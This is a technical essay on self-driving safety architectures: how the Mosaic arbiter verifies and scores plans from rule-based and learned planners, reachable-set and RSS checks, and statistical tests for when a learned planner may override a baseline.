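As with Simplex, engineers can then add a learned component without having to trust it. But Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that the safety of the whole car depends mainly on the verifier's assumptions.

Mosaic's graph has three components: PDM-Closed, FlowDrive\* and an emergency stop. Every tenth of a second it goes through these steps:

1. Both planners produce a plan for the same scene.
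2. The verifier discards any plan that it predicts will lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds.
3. A cost arbitrator scores the plans that remain and picks the one with the higher score, or the learned one if they tie.
4. If no plan remains, a priority arbitrator selects the emergency stop, and the car brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared.

According to KIT MRT's *CITI Drive*, the Karlsruhe institute also uses an arbitration graph in its software for urban driving research. Mosaic's published results come from simulation.

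### The two-second check

Le Large and colleagues switched off the low-speed emergency brakes built into PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* and replaced them with the shared verifier, which applies at every speed. They also raised the braking deceleration from 4.05 m/s², nuPlan's limit for comfortable braking, to 8 m/s².

The stronger brake matters because the verifier gives only two seconds of warning. A car travelling at speed *v* covers 2*v* in that time and needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop when it brakes at *a*. Even if the brakes act at once, it can stop for a stationary obstacle only if *v* is at most 4*a*. That limit is 58 km/h for braking at 4.05 metres per second squared and 115 km/h for braking at 8.

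Stopping may not help against oncoming traffic. Suppose the verifier rejects both plans while the car is passing the cyclist at 40 km/h. The car stops in 1.4 seconds, but because it brakes in a straight line, it ends up partly in the oncoming lane, and whether it avoids a crash depends on the other driver.

The verifier also uses PDM-Closed's constant-velocity forecast, so it cannot predict a cyclist's swerve. Because it counts only at-fault collisions, it would accept a plan to brake so sharply that the vehicle behind runs into the car. Le Large and colleagues kept the check simple because they were running a benchmark study, and they note that a stricter one could replace it without changing the rest of the system.

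### The score

Plans that pass the check receive a score between 0 and 1:

$$S_{\text{total}} = S_{\text{coll}} \times S_{\text{driv}} \times S_{\text{dir}} \times G_{\text{prog}} \times S_{\text{perf}}$$

The first three terms concern safety:

- The collision term *S*<sub>coll</sub> is 1 if the forecast contains no at-fault collision. Otherwise it falls by the share of the car's own area that overlaps with the other object at the worst moment.
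- The drivable-area term *S*<sub>driv</sub> is the fraction of the plan's positions that lie on drivable ground.
- The direction term *S*<sub>dir</sub> is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on how far the car drives against traffic without a break.

The progress gate *G*<sub>prog</sub> penalises plans that barely move. It compares the distance the plan covers along the route with the distance expected at the car's current speed. The gate is 1 if the plan covers at least a fifth of the expected distance, and 0.5 if it covers a tenth.

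The last term is a weighted mean of time to collision *T*, progress *P* and comfort *C*, each between 0 and 1:

$$S_{\text{perf}} = \frac{7T + 5P + 2C}{14}$$

Mosaic calculates *T* by capping the time to collision at three seconds and dividing it by three, so a *T* of 0.8 means 2.4 seconds. Mosaic raises the weight of time to collision from 5 in nuPlan's formula to 7 and drops the speed-limit term.

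Mosaic multiplies the main terms, so a plan that gets a zero in any of them scores zero no matter how much progress it makes. But few bad plans get a zero, because the penalties are gradual. A plan with a tenth of its positions off the road keeps nine tenths of its score, whereas nuPlan gives no points to a car that leaves the drivable area. Le Large and colleagues chose gradual penalties so that the arbitrator could distinguish a slightly bad plan from a very bad one.

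The collision term is very weak for a cyclist. A car 5 metres long and 2 metres wide covers 10 square metres, while a bicycle and its rider cover about one. If the forecast puts the car right over the rider, the overlap is only about a tenth of the car's area, and *S*<sub>coll</sub> is still about 0.9. Time to collision would probably fall too, which lowers the score further. Even so, the cyclist's safety depends mostly on the verifier, which covers only the next two seconds.

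### Scoring the overtake

Return to the cyclist riding at 15 km/h with a car behind. Suppose that all the multiplied terms are 1 for both plans, that both are comfortable, and that the other values are as follows:

| | Weight | Learned plan: overtake | Rule-based plan: follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Progress | 5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Comfort | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total, out of 14 | | 12.1 | 12.0 |
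| Score | | 0.864 | 0.857 |

Mosaic would overtake. The learned plan loses 1.4 points because its time to collision is 0.6 seconds shorter, but it gains 1.5 for its extra progress. A weighted sum always allows this kind of trade. With Mosaic's weights, each additional tenth of progress makes up for about 0.2 seconds of lost time to collision. The outcome is also sensitive to the weights, since the car would stay behind the cyclist if time to collision had a weight of 8 instead of 7.

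The example assumes that moving into the oncoming lane carries no penalty. If the overtake were long enough to bring the direction term down to 0.5, its score would fall to 0.432 and following would score much higher. The choice may therefore depend less on the danger from an approaching car than on how many metres of wrong-way driving the formula allows. The score also ignores how bad a collision would be, so a head-on crash and a gentle bump count the same if both are 2.4 seconds away.

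Under the policy studied here, progress would not count toward the safety score. If *S* is the time-to-collision term alone, the overtake scores 0.2 lower than following the cyclist, so the car follows. If *S* is the product of the three safety terms, both plans score 1, and the car again follows because the learned plan has no lead.

Ranking plans by safety first and using progress only to break ties would favor a plan with 2.9 seconds to collision over one with 2.8, even if the first left the car standing at a junction. Mosaic's three-second cap would help a little, because it treats all plans with more than three seconds to collision as equally safe.

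The time-to-collision term is still worth having. Wang and colleagues ran an ablation of FlowDrive\* on Test14, another set of nuPlan scenarios, in which the planner chose among 30 candidate plans. It scored 92.62 in reactive traffic with progress as the only weighted term, and 93.96 with time to collision and comfort added. How the candidates were generated mattered about as much. When the 30 plans came from random noise alone, without the sideways push that FlowDrive\* applies, the planner reached only 92.37 with the full scorer. An arbiter with two plans has even less to choose from, and better scoring will not help if both are poor.

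### What the verifier achieved

Le Large and colleagues separated the effect of the verifier from the effect of choosing between planners by running Val14's 1,118 scenarios with parts of the system removed. They counted at-fault collisions in reactive traffic:

| System | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original version | 25 |
| FlowDrive\*, original version | 25 |
| Both planners, no verifier | 40 |
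| Both planners with the verifier (full Mosaic) | 16 |
| One planner with the same verifier | 15 or 17, depending on the planner |

The full system has nine fewer collisions than either original planner. But a single planner with the same verifier does just as well, so the gain came from the verifier, and the second planner added nothing measurable. The system is more fairly compared with the original 25 collisions than with the 40 that occurred without a verifier. Those 40 do not show how simply combining two existing planners would perform, because Le Large and colleagues had also switched off each planner's own emergency brake. Even compared with the 25, the improvement combines the effects of a check that works at all speeds and a brake that is twice as strong, and the counts do not show how much each contributed.

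In an earlier version of the paper, Mosaic had 14 collisions, fewer than FlowDrive\* (18) or PDM-Closed (17) when each ran alone with the verifier. Le Large and colleagues concluded that the arbiter could use whichever planner was safer at each moment. In the current version, one planner alone has fewer collisions than the two together. These differences are one to four scenarios out of 1,118, too few to show whether choosing between the planners makes the car safer or less safe.

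The earlier version also reports that the verifier rejected each planner's plan in about 0.3 per cent of time steps, and both plans together in 0.08 per cent, or 141 steps out of 166,806. The emergency stop was in control for about 14 seconds in more than four and a half hours of simulated driving. When at least one plan failed, the other was usable in roughly five cases out of six, so a second planner often avoids an emergency stop. But if the planners failed independently, both would fail in fewer than one step in 100,000. They failed together more than ninety times as often, presumably because some scenes are hard for both. The arbiter also can't correct an error that the planners share with the verifier.

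### What choosing achieved

Choosing between the planners did improve the driving score. Mosaic scored 94.18 in Val14's reactive test, about 1.2 points above FlowDrive\*, the better of its two planners, and 95.56 in the non-reactive test, a lead of three quarters of a point. It also scored zero in at least 26 per cent fewer scenarios than either planner alone. The collision counts barely depend on the second planner, so the gain must come largely from other parts of the score, such as progress.

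The improvement is larger on interPlan's unusual scenes, where Mosaic scored 54.10 and FlowDrive\*, again the better of the two original planners, scored 44.05. The ten-point gain is substantial, equivalent to turning eight of the 80 scenarios from complete failures into perfect drives. It is good evidence that choosing between the two plans helps in unusual scenes overall, but much weaker evidence about overtaking or accident sites in particular. There are only ten scenarios of each kind, so a single scenario that goes from 0 to 100 moves the average for its kind by ten points. A score of 54 also leaves the combined system far from reliable.

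By choosing between the two planners, Mosaic matched or beat both in ten of Val14's 14 scenario types, but in the other four it did worse than the better planner alone. In the earlier version of the paper, it did worse in three. When following a vehicle, it scored 92.74 against 95.10 for FlowDrive\*, and when changing lanes, 92.79 against 94.33 for PDM-Closed. The vehicle-following type has only 15 scenarios, so one bad run could explain the whole loss, while the lane-changing type has 70.

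An arbiter can do worse than its better planner even if it picks the higher-scoring plan every time. The score estimates how well a plan will turn out if the car follows it for several seconds, but the arbiter chooses again after a tenth of a second. Switching between two good plans can therefore produce a poor drive. The forecast behind the score can also be wrong, and the arbiter's scoring formula differs from the one nuPlan uses to judge the drive afterwards.

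### Reachable sets

A stricter verifier would consider everything other road users might do, instead of one forecast for each. Reachability analysis does this by computing a reachable set for each road user, which contains every position and speed they could have at a given time. Any plan that keeps the car out of the space these sets cover is safe, provided that all road users stay within their sets.

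Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, make these assumptions about other vehicles:

- They do not accelerate or brake beyond a fixed limit.
- They do not drive backwards in a lane.
- They stop accelerating once they reach a set maximum speed.
- They change lanes only into a lane with the same driving direction.

Suppose an oncoming car is travelling at 50 km/h, can accelerate or brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, and has a maximum speed of 60 km/h. Mosaic's forecast puts the car 42 metres further along after three seconds. Under the assumptions of Pek and colleagues, it could have stopped after 12 metres or travelled almost 50. The verifier has to treat that whole stretch, plus the length of the car, as occupied.

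The sets grow quickly with time, and Pek and colleagues warn that they can eventually block the entire road. Their framework therefore checks only the first part of the plan, followed by a fail-safe trajectory that brings the car to a safe state, instead of the whole plan. If no new combination passes in time, the car follows the last one that did, as in Black-Box Simplex. If the planner supplies several plans, the framework checks each one and passes on the best verified one according to a cost function, so it could replace Mosaic's verifier with little change to the design.

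Gentler braking in the fail-safe trajectory makes the car more cautious. The car takes longer to stop, so the check must look further ahead, where the sets of positions other road users could reach are larger. At 50 km/h, stopping takes 3.5 seconds at 4 metres per second squared and 1.7 seconds at 8. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 as a compromise between stopping comfortably and not seeming too hesitant to other people.

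Traffic rules keep the sets from becoming too large to be useful. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) gives the example of a road with a no-passing sign. The method first computes all the space another car could physically reach, then removes the parts that car could reach only by breaking the rule. Removing those parts more exactly leaves more room for a safe plan.

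These assumptions would change the result for the cyclist. They allow the rider to use the full width of their own lane but not to enter the oncoming lane, so the reachable set could spread across the rider's lane within a second or two. Overtaking with half of the car in that lane would probably fail the check. Overtaking entirely in the oncoming lane could pass, but only with enough empty road to allow for an approaching driver who speeds up.

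If a road user breaks a rule, Pek and colleagues' framework stops assuming that person will obey it and computes a larger set from then on. The guarantee doesn't cover the violation itself. A rider who suddenly swerves across the centre line is outside the set until the car detects the swerve.

The numerical limits matter as much as the traffic rules. In their tests, Pek and colleagues allowed pedestrians an acceleration of at most 0.6 metres per second squared. At that limit, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second would need over two seconds to stop, although people can stop within a step or two. A higher limit would cover these quick stops but would enlarge the set around every pedestrian near the road.

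A check that uses reachable sets is not necessarily strict. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) used them to decide when a one-tenth-scale racing car should switch to a safety controller. They computed a reachable set for their own car but assumed, as Mosaic does, that the opponent would keep its speed and direction. *SanDRA* (2025), in which a language model makes the driving decisions, uses forecasts of other vehicles' most likely movements to help the car interact with them, and reachable sets to determine which space is forbidden.

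### Evidence for strict checks

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) demonstrated a reachability check on a real car in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. They state that the guarantee holds for the uncertainties and behaviours in the model, so it does not rule out all collisions.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) calls the narrower aim legal safety. A car is legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever others do within the traffic rules. The researchers tested their check on critical urban scenes recorded in real traffic. In one test they paired it with a planner that had no information about other road users, and the car still executed only safe trajectories. This supports Mosaic's finding that a good verifier can make up for a bad planner, at least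 for safety. It doesn't show that such a car would drive well, since a planner that ignores traffic would presumably force it into fail-safe manoeuvres repeatedly.

Benjamin Heydecker, a professor of transport studies at University College London, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm* that the check ensures collision-free travel in "certain specified road and traffic environments". The guarantee does not apply outside those environments or when people break the assumed rules.

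### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for judging whether a car is driving carefully enough. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases the rules on the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, an Intel company that makes driving technology.

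No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by other vehicles can't escape if one of them steers into it. RSS therefore requires that a car never cause an accident and that it leave enough room for other people's reasonable mistakes. If every road user followed these rules, there would be no accidents. The rules also have to allow fairly agile driving, because a car that is too defensive confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

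The rule for following another vehicle shows how this works. The rear car must keep a gap large enough to stop even if the one in front brakes as hard as it reasonably might:

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the time the rear car takes to respond. During that time it may accelerate at up to *a*, and afterwards it brakes at *b*<sub>r</sub> or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *b*<sub>f</sub>.

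Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, *a* is 2, *b*<sub>r</sub> is 4 and *b*<sub>f</sub> is 8. The minimum gap is then 23 metres. If *b*<sub>f</sub> is instead set to 6, because people agree that drivers rarely brake harder than that, the minimum gap falls to 19 metres. A 20-metre gap therefore breaks the rule only with the higher value of *b*<sub>f</sub>. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that developers cannot settle such values alone and want them decided in discussion with regulators. Similarly, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the right line between assertive driving, which RSS permits, and aggressive driving, which it forbids, depends on what a particular society accepts.

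Mosaic's score would not reflect the danger in this example. If both cars keep their present speed, they never collide, so the time-to-collision term is 1 whether the gap is 23 metres or 3. PDM-Closed keeps its distance because the Intelligent Driver Model includes a safety margin. A learned planner that had picked up tailgating from human drivers would not score lower for it, as long as the vehicle ahead did not brake.

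*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs mechanically, to show that cars following the RSS rules do not collide with vehicles ahead or behind. The proof therefore applies to following the cyclist but not to the space beside the rider during an overtake.

The three checks make different assumptions about other people:

| Check | What other road users may do | If the cyclist swerves within the lane |
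|---|---|---|
| Mosaic's verifier | Keep their present speed and direction | The verifier cannot foresee it |
| Reachable sets, with the assumptions of Pek and colleagues | Anything within the physical limits and traffic rules in the model | The check allows for it in advance |
| RSS | Anything within agreed limits on reasonable behaviour | The check allows for it if the swerve is within those limits |

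### Using a strict check in the comparison

A strict check gives only a pass or a fail, but the policy depends on how much safer one plan is than the other. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the learned plan can score as safer only when it passes and the rule-based plan fails. In the cyclist case, following at a proper distance passes, so no other plan could score higher. This scoring would also make overrides rare.

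The learned plan could still be safer where PDM-Closed's forecast is wrong. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead. PDM-Closed forecasts that they will keep walking and plans to drive through the space they are about to leave, while the learned plan slows down. If the pedestrian hesitates, the rule-based plan may no longer leave room to stop. Mosaic's verifier would accept both plans because it uses the same forecast as PDM-Closed, and the faster plan might then score higher. If the verifier instead used a reachable set that included the pedestrian slowing down, it would reject the rule-based plan and accept the learned one. The arbiter would then have a reason to override that an engineer can read.

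## Setting how much better the learned plan must be

If only one plan passes the safety check, the choice is easy. Usually both pass, and the arbiter has to compare their scores. Designers therefore have to decide how large a lead makes the learned plan clearly better, and how to allow for errors in the scores.

### Four tests of "clearly better"

In the cyclist example, Mosaic's formula put the overtake just ahead of following, by 0.864 to 0.857. The overtake scored higher for progress (0.9 against 0.6) but lower for time to collision (0.8 against 1.0). Four possible tests give these results:

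| Test the learned plan must pass | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Higher total score | The lead is 0.007 | Overtake |
| Total score higher by at least 0.05 | The lead is 0.007 | Follow |
| Better on every measure | Time to collision falls by 0.2 | Follow |
| Time to collision worse by no more than a tolerance, and progress clearly better | Time to collision falls by 0.2, progress rises by 0.3 | Overtake if the tolerance is 0.25, follow if it is 0.1 |

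If the car simply picks the plan with the higher total, a lead of 0.007 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. Requiring the learned plan to win by a margin prevents this, but the margin's effect is hard to judge from the number alone. With Mosaic's weights, a margin of 0.05 equals 0.7 of the 14 weighted points. An overtake that shortens the time to collision by 0.6 seconds loses 1.4 points. Even with perfect progress, it would gain only 2 points over following the cyclist, so it would lead by at most 0.6 points, which is less than the margin. The margin therefore rules out every overtake of this cyclist that shortens the time to collision by 0.6 seconds, which the designer may not have intended.

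A margin on the total score does not protect safety either. Suppose the car is stuck behind something slower, and the rule-based plan scores only 0.2 for progress. A learned plan with a perfect progress score gains 4 points and clears the margin even if it cuts the time to collision by 1.4 seconds.

Rule-based planners already use margins of this kind. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024) uses a lane-changing rule called MOBIL, which adds up the acceleration that the car and the drivers behind it would gain or lose from a lane change. The car changes lanes only if the total exceeds a threshold. An engineer can picture a threshold in metres per second squared more easily than 0.05 of a score that mixes safety, progress and comfort.

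If the learned plan must be better on every measure, extra progress can't make up for lost safety. But taken literally, this rule would block any override when both plans are fully comfortable, because the learned plan can't beat a comfort score of 1.0. A more usable rule requires the learned plan to be at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, though the overtake fails this rule too.

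The last test in the table is a non-inferiority test, a method from drug trials. A new drug that is easier to take may be acceptable even if it works slightly less well, as long as the loss stays within a tolerance fixed in advance. For the overtake, a tolerance of 0.25 allows a loss of 0.75 seconds and a tolerance of 0.1 allows 0.3 seconds. The overtake loses 0.6 seconds, so it passes with the first tolerance and fails with the second. People can at least debate the tolerance in plain terms, as seconds of warning given up for faster progress.

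The policy requires the learned plan to be safer than the rule-based one. Non-inferiority is a weaker requirement because it would let the car use a learned plan that is somewhat less safe.

### Allowing for errors in the scores

A score is an estimate based on a forecast, so the real advantage of the learned plan may be larger or smaller than the calculated one. One way to allow for this is to subtract a multiple of the standard error, which measures the typical size of the error in an estimate:

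$$\hat{d} - z \times SE \ge m$$

Here *d̂* is the estimated advantage of the learned plan, *SE* is its standard error and *m* is the margin. The left-hand side is a lower confidence bound. If the errors are normally distributed, setting *z* to 1.645 gives a one-sided 95 per cent bound, meaning that the true advantage lies above a bound calculated this way 95 times in 100.

Suppose the estimated advantage is 0.05 and the margin is zero. If the standard error is 0.04, the lower bound is about −0.016, so the learned plan may be worse and the rule-based plan stays in control. If the standard error is 0.02, the lower bound is about 0.017 and the learned plan may override. If the designers raised the margin to 0.05, the estimate would have to reach 0.083 with the smaller standard error.

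With a margin of zero, the overtake's lead of 0.007 would pass only if its standard error were below about 0.0043. If time to collision were the only source of error, the arbiter would need to estimate the difference in time to collision between the two plans to within about 0.03 seconds. With a tolerance of 0.25 and an estimated loss of 0.2, the overtake passes a 95 per cent non-inferiority test only if the standard error of the loss is at most 0.03, or 0.09 seconds.

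A scorer that uses a single forecast, like Mosaic's, gives each plan one score and no standard error. Designers could instead score both plans under many forecasts, in which the cyclist speeds up, slows down or drifts sideways. If the difference between the plans' scores varied across forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.04 with a hundred forecasts and 0.02 with four hundred. The arbiter would have to score both plans under every forecast within a tenth of a second.

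More forecasts help only if they are realistic. If every forecast assumes that the cyclist rides straight on, the standard error can become tiny while the comparison is still wrong if the cyclist swerves. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) separates uncertainty about what other road users will do from uncertainty about the learned model itself. A model can be unreliable because it had too little training data for a scene, or because training did not fit the data well. Varying the forecast reveals neither problem.

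### Why 5 per cent is too high an error rate

An arbiter repeats a 95 per cent test 600 times a minute, which makes the test less strict than it sounds. If the learned plan is no better than the rule-based one, the test still passes it in 5 per cent of decisions, or about 30 wrong overrides a minute. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong override during a three-second overtake would be 79 per cent.

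A simple remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of decisions. To keep the chance of any wrong override in a minute below 5 per cent, each decision gets an error rate of 0.05/600, or about 1 in 12,000. The required advantage then rises as follows, with a margin of zero:

| Period with at most a 5 per cent chance of a wrong override | Decisions | Standard errors needed | Advantage needed if *SE* = 0.02 | Advantage needed if *SE* = 0.04 |
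|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single decision | 1 | 1.645 | 0.033 | 0.066 |
| Three seconds | 30 | 2.94 | 0.059 | 0.117 |
| One minute | 600 | 3.77 | 0.075 | 0.151 |
| One hour | 36,000 | 4.69 | 0.094 | 0.187 |

An advantage of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02 is enough to override the rule-based plan for a single decision, but not for a three-second overtake. Covering an hour instead of a minute raises the required advantage only slightly, but only because the calculation assumes that scoring errors follow a normal distribution even almost five standard errors from its centre. Real scoring errors may have many more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts.

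In practice, errors in successive decisions are correlated. Two scenes a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a forecast that misjudges the cyclist in one will usually misjudge the cyclist in the next. This makes the correction stricter than necessary, since 600 decisions offer far fewer than 600 separate chances of error. But it also makes errors last longer. A wrong override lasting a tenth of a second moves the car very little, while one lasting two seconds can put it in the oncoming lane. Averaging the last ten scores would not help if all ten contained the same mistake.

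### How a baseline can limit the damage

Reinforcement learning researchers study this kind of override as safe policy improvement. The policy is the planner, and its return is the sum of the rewards it collects over a drive, usually with less weight on later rewards. Safe policy improvement means changing the policy without lowering its expected return.

The basic argument starts with a car that follows the rule-based planner for a whole trip. The arbiter then takes over only the first decision. It may choose a learned action only if that action, followed by rule-based driving for the rest of the trip, has at least as high an expected return as rule-based driving throughout, so the trip's expected return cannot fall. The same is true when the arbiter also takes over the second decision under the same condition, then the third, and so on. A car that uses the arbiter at every decision therefore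 does at least as well on average as one that uses only the rule-based planner.

For this to hold, the arbiter needs the true expected returns, and in practice it has only estimates. If each override looks better than it is by an amount *ε*, the total loss can reach

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where *γ* is the discount factor, the amount by which each later reward shrinks from one decision to the next. Zhou and colleagues use 0.995, so errors can add up to 200 times *ε*. In their tests a successful trip earns a reward of 1. If every decision were an override, and each looked better than it was by only 0.005, the guarantee would allow the loss of the whole reward. That is the worst case, but it explains why small errors in each decision matter.

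Huang and colleagues use a fixed margin while training a planner with human help. When the human trainer takes over, the trainer's action replaces the rule-based one only if its estimated return, averaged across several neural networks, is higher by at least a small threshold. They conclude that the combination performs at least as well as the rule-based planner, but this holds only if the estimates are accurate enough. Because the threshold is the same everywhere, it makes no extra allowance for error in unfamiliar scenes. A confidence bound requires a larger lead where the estimate is less certain.

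The theory's guarantee also covers only the expected return. A planner can have a higher return than the baseline because it drives faster, even if it crashes more often. The policy studied here would therefore need either a return that measures only safety or a separate safety test.

### Confidence-aware reinforcement learning

Hoel (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, trained several neural networks to estimate the value of each action at a simulated junction. Hoel measured uncertainty as the spread of their estimates relative to the average, and the car took a safe action when uncertainty was too high. This removed all collisions in situations like those in training and most collisions in others. The criterion measures the learned planner's uncertainty, but not whether that planner is better than a rule-based one.

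Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021) added that comparison in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*. Their learned planner acts only when the rule-based planner seems to be having difficulty and confidence in the learned planner is high. They wanted to improve a car's driving with a learned planner that had not finished training, so the rule-based planner had to keep control wherever there was little data.

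They estimate confidence with the Lindeberg–Lévy theorem, the standard form of the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent results from the same distribution is approximately normal, with a standard error equal to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results. If a manoeuvre's returns have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.08 with 25 recorded attempts and 0.04 with 100. The theorem assumes a large sample, but the scenes in which a rule-based planner struggles are often rare. It also assumes that results are independent, and successive moments from the same drive are not.

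In a simulated two-lane roundabout, the combination outperformed both the learned and the rule-based planner on their own, which supports the design for one kind of road. Requiring the rule-based planner to be in difficulty makes the design more cautious than using a margin alone. A car safely following a slow cyclist could not switch to the learned plan unless its designers counted a long delay as a difficulty.

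*Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system meant to ensure that further training never makes the car worse. The system learns from data collected during driving, without a long training phase beforehand, and uses a worst-case confidence value to decide when to rely on what it has learned. The paper reports that it matched or outperformed the default planner at every stage, in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which was also demonstrated at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. The road tests show that the method can run on a real car, but a few demonstrations cannot guarantee that it will match the default planner at every stage of training. That guarantee still depends on the confidence estimate being right.

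Zhou and colleagues, from the same group at Tsinghua University, published a version whose workings are easier to follow. They train ten value networks, each of which estimates the return if the car takes a given action and the baseline planner drives afterwards. This is the quantity that the step-by-step argument requires. The networks start from different random values and train on different random selections of the data, so their estimates should agree where data are plentiful and differ where they are scarce. The learned action replaces the baseline's only if it meets three conditions:

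- Its average estimated value is at least as high as that of the baseline's action.
- The share of networks that rate it above the baseline's action exceeds a threshold.
- Both actions have received enough training in similar situations.

The test was a left turn at a T-junction without traffic lights in CARLA, a driving simulator. The baseline was a rule-based planner that compares seven candidate paths at speeds of up to 30 km/h. An attempt failed if the car crashed or stood still for about five seconds. Over 300,000 frames of training, the combined system's success rate rose from 67.2 to 94.8 per cent, with 1,000 attempts in each test. The learned planner alone did worse than the baseline until about 120,000 steps, but the combined system did better than the baseline throughout.

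With that many attempts, chance cannot explain the improvement. But the reward was 1 for completing the turn and 0 for crashing or getting stuck, so the value networks scored the two failures as equally bad. If the car got stuck two fewer times but crashed once more, that would count as an improvement. The final system failed in 52 of 1,000 attempts, and the success rate doesn't show how many of those were crashes.

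In one case, the car began its turn with the learned planner while the variance of the ten estimates was 0.007. After 0.2 seconds the variance had risen to 0.028, and the learned planner had no training on its chosen action in that situation. The baseline took over and braked almost to a standstill. The learned planner resumed 0.6 seconds into the sequence and completed the turn. The confidence test prevented a likely collision with a turning vehicle.

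Agreement between the networks was not always a reliable sign. In another example, the variance was only 0.017 for a situation the networks had never trained on, compared with 0.005 for one they had trained on 431 times. Networks with the same structure and overlapping data can make the same mistake, so the training count matters even when all ten agree. Zhou and colleagues found that adding the count improved performance, but that requiring more than about 80 rounds of training made performance worse, because the baseline then replaced too many good learned actions.

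Similarly, after full training, raising the threshold for agreement among the networks above 40 per cent reduced both the use of the learned planner and the success rate. At 100 per cent the baseline always drove, because the share of networks in agreement had to exceed the threshold. A strict margin is most useful while the learned planner is poor, but once the planner is good, the same margin keeps the car on the worse plan more often.

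### A planner that accepts only proven updates

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies a confidence bound to a different decision, namely whether a newly trained version of a learned planner should replace the previous one. The method builds on high-confidence policy improvement (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). It uses recordings of the old version to estimate how well the new version would drive, before the new version controls the car.

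The estimate relies on importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded drives that the new version would be more likely to produce. For a drive with return *R*, the weighted return is

$$X = R \times \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where each *π* is the probability that a version takes action *a*<sub>t</sub> in situation *s*<sub>t</sub>. Suppose the old version overtakes a cyclist in 20 per cent of cases and the new one in 40 per cent, and that overtaking returns 0.5 and following returns 0.2. Each recorded overtake counts double, and each recorded case of following counts 0.6/0.8, or three quarters. In 100 recordings, the weighted average is (20 × 2 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.75 × 0.2)/100, or 0.32. This is the new version's true average, against 0.26 for the old one.

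Hu and colleagues use the bootstrap to find a lower bound on the new version's performance. Their software draws 2,000 random samples from the weighted returns, with replacement, and calculates the average of each. A low percentile of these averages, corrected for bias and skew, becomes the bound. The new version replaces the old one only if this bound exceeds the old version's estimated performance. The default confidence level is 90 per cent.

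The weights become unstable over long drives because they multiply across actions. If the new version is 10 per cent more likely to take each of 30 actions (three seconds at ten decisions a second), the drive gets a weight of 17. If it is 10 per cent less likely to take each one, the weight is 0.04. A few recordings can then dominate the average. Each round of data collection adds only 26 drives to the test set, too few to show how a planner handles rare dangers.

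The method also cannot evaluate actions that the old version never takes. This would be a serious problem for an arbiter with PDM-Closed as the baseline, because PDM-Closed always chooses the same plan in the same situation and never changes lanes. No weighting of its recordings can show how a full overtake would turn out, so that evidence has to come from simulation or human drivers.

Hu and colleagues call the resulting improvement monotonic, meaning that performance never falls. The test makes a decline less likely but cannot rule it out. At 90 per cent confidence, up to one in ten new versions that are no better will still pass. If training produced ten such versions and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing could reach about 65 per cent. The bound also accounts for uncertainty only in the new version's performance and treats the old version's estimated average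 as exact. In their simulations, a higher confidence level led to fewer updates and steadier improvement.

In a second comparison, made while the car drives, the learned planner is in control only if its return exceeds that of a rule-based planner built from IDM and MOBIL. Any higher return is enough. Hu and colleagues state no confidence bound for this choice, although it is the one that resembles an override. Their strict test compares the learned planner only with its own earlier version.

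The tests covered two emergencies, with 100 runs of each. In one, a truck 15 metres ahead cuts in from the next lane. In the other, a vehicle 10 metres ahead brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The learned planner avoided a collision in every run, while the rule-based planner avoided one in 27 runs with the truck and none with the braking vehicle. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method without the confidence test, avoided a collision in 80 runs with the truck and all 100 with the braking vehicle, so the confidence test made no difference to the success rate in the braking emergency.

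The braking emergency is also very hard to survive by braking alone. If both vehicles start at the same speed and the rear one can brake at only 5 metres per second squared, the learned planner's limit, braking cannot prevent a collision above about 59 km/h. The learned planner escaped by changing lanes. This is good evidence that an override can be valuable in an emergency, but the result depends on a baseline that handles the situation badly.

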